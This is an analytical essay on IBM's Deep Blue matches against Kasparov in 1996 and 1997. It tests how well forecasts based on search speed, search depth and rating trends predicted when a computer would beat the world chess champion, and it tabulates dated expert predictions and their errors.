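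The new machine was supposed to play in 1992 but was not ready. Hsu's slides show that full-scale design of its chess chip began only that year. He worked on the chip alone, and Chabris reports that the project was nearly cancelled more than once. The first chips arrived in September 1995 and had faults. The corrected chips arrived in January 1996, a month before the 1996 match, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001).

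The 1996 machine had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. The team first ran it at full size about two weeks before the match, and it still failed about once every four hours. The full machine had never played a game under tournament conditions.

Experts disagreed about who would win. Levy thought Kasparov could win 6–0. According to HackerNoon's *Machines That Play (Deep Blue)*, Newborn predicted that the computer would win 4½–1½, because he thought that a computer that becomes better than you soon becomes clearly better. A score of 4½ out of six corresponds to a rating lead of 191 points. The team's 1990 coefficient of 80 points per doubling gives almost the same lead, 185 points, for a machine searching 50 million positions per second.

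Deep Blue won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at the standard time limit. The score was 2–2 after four games, and Kasparov won the last two. He had offered a draw on move 23 of the fifth game, but the Deep Blue team refused, and the machine then played badly. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Hoane called the refusal the match's only human error. If the team had accepted and the sixth game had gone the same way, Kasparov would have won 3½–2½ instead of 4–2.

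The 4–2 score puts Deep Blue 120 rating points below Kasparov. Hsu (1999) writes that Deep Blue lost the last two games because Kasparov had found its weaknesses, and concludes that speed alone apparently wasn't enough.

### The 1997 match

*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch. He had dominated the end of the 1996 match and had just scored 8½ out of 11 at Linares, one of the strongest tournaments of the year. A score of four points would again have put the machine 120 rating points behind him, so these experts were predicting that a year's work on it would make little difference.

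A calculation from speed also favoured Kasparov. In a newsgroup thread started by Jouni Uski, John Stanback assumed that a good program was rated 2200 at 1,000 positions per second. He added 70 points for the first doubling of speed and 10% less for each doubling after that. These gains can't total more than 700 points, so on his assumptions extra speed could not raise the program's rating above 2900. He equated Deep Blue with an ordinary program searching 64 million positions per second and estimated its rating at 2763. A machine with that rating should score about 2½ points out of six against a champion rated 2815.

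Kasparov won the first game with the quiet play that usually worked against computers. Deep Blue outplayed him in the second, and he resigned. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw by checking the machine's king indefinitely. The next three games were drawn, although he missed at least one win in the fourth. In the sixth he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves.

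Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that most of the computer chess community had not expected Deep Blue to win yet. The experts had been about right in 1996, when their forecasts covered a very wide range that included Kasparov's score. Their 1997 forecasts largely agreed with each other but were wrong.

### The machine IBM planned and the one it built

Deep Blue was considerably slower than the machine that Hsu and colleagues had described in 1990.

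| | Planned in 1990 | Deep Blue in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second for each chip | at least 3 million | 2–2.5 million |
| Number of chess chips | 1,000 | 480 |
| Useful share of the chips' combined speed | about 30% | about 8–12% |
| Useful positions per second | about 900 million | about 75–145 million |

The last row is the product of the three above it. Campbell and colleagues had only indirect evidence for the efficiency of the full machine. At an efficiency of 8% to 12%, its 480 chips would have completed a search 38 to 58 times as fast as one chip. A 24-chip version was much more efficient, at 30% in positions with many forcing moves and 75% in quieter ones. Alliot had asked in 1990 whether speed would keep rising in proportion to the number of processors, and these figures show that it didn't.

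Deep Blue examined more positions than the last row suggests, but much of the work was wasted. It averaged about 100 million positions per second in tactical play and close to 200 million in quiet play. During the match, it averaged 126 million per second over searches longer than a minute, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million. Hsu gives the sustained speed as 200 million, about a fifth of the chips' theoretical maximum.

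### Testing 80 points per doubling

The 1990 projection of 3400 was for a machine searching about a billion positions per second. To test the team's method fairly, it has to be applied to the speed that Deep Blue reached. Going from Deep Thought's 750,000 positions per second to 200 million is a 267-fold increase, or 8.06 doublings. Starting from Deep Thought's performance rating of 2600, the predicted rating is

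2600 + 80 × 8.06 = 3245

Deep Blue scored 3½ out of six, or 58.3%, so its performance was

400 × log₁₀(0.583 / 0.417) = 58

points above Kasparov's rating. Hsu puts that rating at about 2815 and Schaeffer and Plaat at 2820, a negligible difference. But these are international ratings, and Deep Thought's was American. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on how Kasparov's rating is converted.

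| Kasparov's rating | Deep Blue's performance | Shortfall from 3245 | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2815, the international figure | 2873 | 372 | 34 |
| 2900, the team's 1990 figure | 2958 | 287 | 44 |
| 2965, adding Levy's 150 points | 3023 | 222 | 52 |

The top row mixes two rating pools, which makes the projection look worse than it was. The middle row is the most natural test, because the team measured Deep Thought against a Kasparov rated 2900. On that scale, the machine went from 300 points behind him to 58 ahead, a gain of 358 points over about eight doublings. If Deep Thought started 350 points behind, going by its official rating, the gain was 408 points, or 51 per doubling.

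A coefficient of about 45 to 50 is a little over half of what the team had assumed. It also includes the gains from everything else that improved between 1990 and 1997, such as the evaluation function, so the effect of speed alone was probably smaller.

The original forecast of 3400 was about 440 points too high on this scale. Roughly 155 of those points arose because the machine, which was also late, was slower than planned, and 287 because the coefficient for converting speed to strength was too large.

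Counting only useful positions makes the projection look somewhat better. At 75 to 145 million useful positions per second, Deep Blue was 6.7 to 7.6 doublings faster than Deep Thought. This lowers the predicted rating to between about 3135 and 3205 and raises the measured gain to between 47 and 54 points per doubling. The correction is slightly too large, since Deep Thought's two processors must also have duplicated some work.

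Games against other grandmasters give a similar figure. Deep Blue Jr., a small 24-chip version of the machine, searched 20 to 30 million positions per second. It scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose international ratings averaged in the high 2500s, which implies a rating of about 2770. If Deep Thought's 2600 was worth about 2500 internationally, the gain was 270 points over roughly five doublings, or a little over 50 per doubling. This is only a rough check, because these were training games against people on the project and Hsu doesn't say how many were played.

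### The error on six games

Six games are far too few to measure a player's strength well. Deep Blue won two, drew three and lost one, which gives the rating difference a standard error of about 100 points. The 95% range for Deep Blue's strength runs from about 140 points below Kasparov to 310 above him. If Kasparov's rating is taken as 2900, the gain per doubling could have been from 20 to 76 points.

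The 1990 coefficient lies just outside that range. A machine rated 3245 should score 88% against a 2900 champion, and would score 3½ points or fewer out of six in about one match in fifty. Counting useful speed instead lowers the predicted rating to 3135 and raises that chance to about one in nine. The 1997 match alone is therefore fairly weak evidence against 80 points per doubling.

The 1996 match is stronger evidence against the estimate of 80 points per doubling of speed. At 50 million positions per second, that rate would have put Deep Blue 185 points ahead of Kasparov. A player with that lead scores two points or fewer out of six less than 1% of the time, and Deep Blue scored two. Measured by its result in that match, Deep Blue gained only 30 points per doubling over Deep Thought if it searched 50 million positions per second, or 25 if it searched 100 million.

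The scores also don't show clearly how much Deep Blue improved between the matches. Its performance rating rose by 179 points relative to Kasparov, with a standard error of about 155. Its speed only doubled, from 50–100 million positions per second to 100–200 million, which can't account for most of a 179-point gain even at the team's rate. The rest could be due to better chess knowledge, worse play by Kasparov or chance.

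Stanback's pessimistic figure of 2763 was also fairly accurate. It was 110 points, or about one standard error, below Deep Blue's performance on the international scale. His rule adds fewer than 20 points per doubling at the speeds between Deep Thought and Deep Blue, whereas Hsu's team had assumed 80. The measured gain per doubling fell between the two.

### The revised forecast of 1995

In 1995, the Deep Blue team published the most accurate forecast of the match. It allowed 200 rating points for Kasparov's preparation and estimated that an even match would require at least 150 million positions per second.

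The 1996 machine searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. At 77 rating points per doubling of speed, the forecast put it 45 to 120 points below Kasparov, and it performed 120 points below him. The 1997 machine averaged 126 million positions per second, which put it about 20 points below Kasparov, and it performed 58 points above him. Both predictions are within the error of a six-game match. The unrounded form of the team's calculation, which has the machine equal Kasparov at 97 million positions per second, fits about as well.

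This doesn't confirm the coefficient, because two different accounts of the machine's progress predict almost the same scores. Suppose each doubling added 80 points and Kasparov's preparation took away 200. Eight doublings would then bring a net gain of 440 points, or 55 per doubling. The gain would be the same if preparation had no effect and each doubling added 55 points, so games against one well-prepared opponent can't distinguish the two accounts.

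Kasparov also had much less material to prepare with in 1997 than in 1989, when he had all of Deep Thought's games. The team worked on the rebuilt Deep Blue in secret, and after losing, Kasparov asked for the records of ten of its games before any rematch. The 200-point allowance may have been about right for 1996, when he learned the machine's weaknesses during the match, but too large for 1997.

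### Depth and Thompson's estimate

The conversion from speed to depth held up much better than the conversion from depth to rating. Campbell and colleagues fitted a line to the timings from the match and found that a three-minute search reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies.

Extrapolating from Belle's figures from the early 1980s gives almost exactly that depth. Belle searched eight plies at 160,000 positions per second. With a branching factor of 5.5, Deep Blue's average speed of 126 million positions per second adds 3.9 plies, for a total of 11.9. At 200 million, the total is 12.2.

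The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Deep Blue used only part of its speed for full-width search. Its designers found that extending selected lines typically reduced the full-width depth by two plies. Without the extensions, it would have reached about 14 plies, slightly deeper than the 1990 projection implies. The team had expected 14 or 15 plies at a billion positions per second, but Deep Blue's speed of 126 million was about eight times slower, which lowers the expected depth by 1.2 plies.

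Deep Blue's full-width search depth of 12 plies was also within the 12 or 13 that Thompson thought would make a program a contender for the title, though not a certain winner. That describes the 1997 machine very well. But Deep Blue differed from a faster Belle searching to the same depth, because its extensions followed forcing lines to about 40 plies and its evaluation function was far more elaborate.

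If Belle was rated between 2200 and 2300 at eight plies and Deep Blue 2958 at 12.2, each extra ply added about 155 to 180 points, less than the 217 in Belle's round robin. That range includes the 175 points per ply from Hitech's matches against Lotech, which fits the suspicion that self-play exaggerates the gain.

### Chess knowledge and grandmaster help

Between the two Deep Blue matches, Campbell and colleagues worked mostly on chess knowledge because they had decided that the machine's search was good enough. They spent most of the year designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function, which recognized over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400.

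Hsu estimates that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster. At the 1990 coefficient of 80 points per doubling, that would have added 80 to 160 rating points. The team chose not to do this work, which suggests that its members no longer trusted the coefficient, or that they expected a larger gain from chess knowledge.

Some of the new features addressed problems seen in the 1996 games, or in test games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who had worked on the machine full time since August 1996. One feature concerned rooks behind their own pawns. A pawn normally blocks the rook, but the line may open if the pawn can capture an enemy pawn, so the new chip gave the rook about half the value of an open line. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

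Three other grandmasters helped Benjamin prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions. None of the openings prepared specially for Kasparov came up in the match. Hsu also let the team change the weight of each feature between games so that they could correct any weakness Kasparov discovered, and they did change weights during the match.

An early test of the new chip gives a rough idea of how much chess knowledge added at equal speed. Because of a hardware fault, a single chip ran at only 7% to 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. It still won all ten games against two leading commercial programs. Hsu calculates with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 points stronger. At 45 points per doubling of speed, gaining 200 points from speed alone would take more than four doublings.

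Hsu didn't think that results between programs carried over to games against people. The chips scored 95% in 40 games against commercial programs, which implies a lead of 300 to 500 rating points. But he found that they were repeatedly exploiting the same positional weaknesses, and wrote that the figure had no bearing on their real playing strength. Self-play results have the same problem.

*So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a July 1997 article in the computer magazine *BYTE*, gave speed more of the credit, arguing that the designers had gone to extraordinary lengths to exploit it ever since their first machine. This is true of the project as a whole, but Deep Blue had already gained six or seven of its eight doublings in speed over Deep Thought by February 1996, when it lost to Kasparov 4–2. Speed brought Deep Blue close to Kasparov's level, and chess knowledge quite plausibly made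 up the remaining difference.

### Kasparov's play

Kasparov also contributed to the result. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that he had played better chess overall but failed to use his chances. They didn't accept that the match had shown Deep Blue to be stronger than the best human players.

They blamed Kasparov's preparation and his choice of openings. He said he had prepared the conventional strategy against computers, which was to avoid early confrontation, manoeuvre slowly and wait for positional mistakes. It worked only in the first game. As Black, he chose openings he rarely played, including those in the second and sixth games, which he lost.

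Kasparov's 1990 argument about preparation held up in 1996, when he found Deep Blue's weaknesses within a few games. By 1997 the team had corrected many of them, and his preparation for computers in general led him into positions that suited the machine better than they suited him. None of the rating forecasts could have predicted this.

The second game may have affected the later ones. Kasparov said it left a scar in his memory and kept him from his usual concentration. He suggested that people had chosen some of the machine's moves, which angered the Deep Blue team. Schaeffer and Plaat saw nothing mysterious in the moves he questioned. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes, five times its normal allowance, on the move that impressed him most, and its search was deep enough to find the reasons for that move. The draw it allowed at the end of the game was just beyond its search depth.

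### The dated forecasts

Levy (1997) compared the predictions of the previous two decades with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and one on yearly gains in strength. The table below gives a similar comparison for every dated forecast of a computer champion mentioned so far. The error is the difference between the forecast year and 1997. For a forecast such as "within ten years", the forecast year is the last year of the period.

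| Forecaster | Made | Forecast year | Method | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | Success of programs in other fields | 30 early |
| Levy | 1978 | 1988–98 | His match against Chess 4.7 | Within range |
| Thompson, as mclure reported | 1981 | 2006–11 | Not stated | 9–14 late |
| mclure | 1981 | 2006–21 | Search combined with stored patterns | 9–24 late |
| Newborn | 1984 | 1989 | Not stated | 8 early |
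| Scherzer and Hyatt | 1984 | About 2000 | Not stated | 3 late |
| Levy's graph | 1986 | 1994 | Rating trend | 3 early |
| Berliner | 1989 | 1992 | Not stated | 5 early |
| Edmonton poll, median | 1989 | 2000 | Expert opinion | 3 late |
| Edmonton poll, mean | 1989 | 2005 | Expert opinion | 8 late |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | Answer to the poll | 3 early |
| Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | Answer to the poll | 2 early |
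| Hyatt | 1989 | 2000 | Answer to the poll | 3 late |
| Levy | 1989 | 2014 | Answer to the poll | 17 late |
| Kasparov | 1989 | 2000 or later | Judgement of machines' play | At least 3 late |
| Adams | 1990 | 1994 | Not stated | 3 early |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | 1992 at the earliest | Speed of a planned machine | 5 early |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | 2000 | Not stated | 3 late |
| Edwards | About 1990 | 1995 | Bet | 2 early |
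| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–20 | Gaps in programs' chess knowledge | 13–23 late |
| Wedding | 1993 | 2020 | Not stated | 23 late |
| Eassa | 1993 | 2003 | Not stated | 6 late |
| Coles | About 1993 | 1997 | Two rating trends | None |

Marsland, Cahlander, Kasparov and Rubin each answered "never" at some point, so those answers have no finite error. AGIRecord, a website that lists predictions about AI, dates Simon and Newell's forecast from its publication in 1958, which moves their deadline to 1968.

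Some forecasters also dated lesser achievements.

| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averbakh | 1963 | Machine competes with grandmasters by about 1998 | 1988, 10 years sooner |
| McCarthy | 1968 | Program beats Levy by 1978 | 1989, 11 years later |
| Levy | 1973 | No International Master before 2000 | That strength by about 1990 |
| Levy | 1984 | Program beats a grandmaster in a tournament by 1994 | 1988, within the deadline |
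| Edwards | 1985 | USCF rating of 2400 by the end of 1990 | 1988, within the deadline |
| Kasparov | 1988 | No grandmaster loses before 2000 | 1988, within ten months |
| Wedding and Rubin | 1993 | Program wins a game against the champion in 1996 | 1996, correct |
| Eassa | 1993 | The same in 1993 | 1996, 3 years later |

The two forecasts from rating trends did well. Levy's graph was three years early over a span of eleven years, and Coles's lines crossed in the right year. But Coles's exact answer owed much to luck, because his line would have given 2000 if he had started it from Deep Thought's latest rating.

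A five-year error is much more serious in a forecast made shortly before the event than in one made decades earlier. In their 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues hoped to win within about two years, though they gave 1992 only as the earliest date. It took six and a half years, roughly three times as long. Simon and Newell's forecast, the most famous failed prediction in the field, was wrong by a factor of four. Hsu and colleagues' schedule was proportionally almost as optimistic, even though they had far better evidence for their estimate of the machine's strength.

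Hyatt's and Levy's forecasts became less accurate as the match approached. Hyatt's error grew from 3 years in 1989 to at least 13 in 1993. Levy's graph missed by 3 years, and his answer to the Edmonton poll, reported in Whitley (1993), missed by 17. The match showed that a machine could beat the champion without overcoming every weakness Hyatt and Levy had seen.

### If Kasparov had not lost

Slightly different game results would have changed the error of every forecast in the longer table. If Kasparov had played on in the second game and drawn it, with the other results unchanged, the match would have been tied 3–3. If he had also won the fourth, he would have won the match 3½–2½.

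It's hard to say when a computer would then have beaten the champion. Kasparov wanted a ten-game rematch that autumn. In 1999, Hsu thought a desktop machine with a new chip might beat the champion in a formal match as early as 2000. If nobody had built another special machine, the date might have depended on programs for ordinary computers, whose best rating on the Swedish list didn't pass Kasparov's peak until 2006. The table compares 2000 and 2006 with the actual year, 1997.

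| Forecast | If the event came in 1997 | In 2000 | In 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, 1992 | 5 early | 8 early | 14 early |
| Levy's graph, 1994 | 3 early | 6 early | 12 early |
| Coles, 1997 | None | 3 early | 9 early |
| Edmonton median, 2000 | 3 late | None | 6 early |
| Edmonton mean, 2005 | 8 late | 5 late | 1 early |
| Thompson, 2006–11 | 9–14 late | 6–11 late | Within range |
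| Hyatt in 1993, 2010–20 | 13–23 late | 10–20 late | 4–14 late |

If the same machine had failed to win in 1997 and the first win had come in 2000, the experts polled in Edmonton would have been more accurate than the trend lines. If the first win had come in 2006, Thompson's pessimistic guess from 1981 would have looked remarkably good, and the trend lines would have been about a decade early.

The estimate of Deep Blue's strength would have changed much less. A tied match would have lowered the estimated gain since Deep Thought from 44 points per doubling to 37, and a 3½–2½ loss would have lowered it to 30. Both values are well within the 20 to 76 points that the actual result allows.
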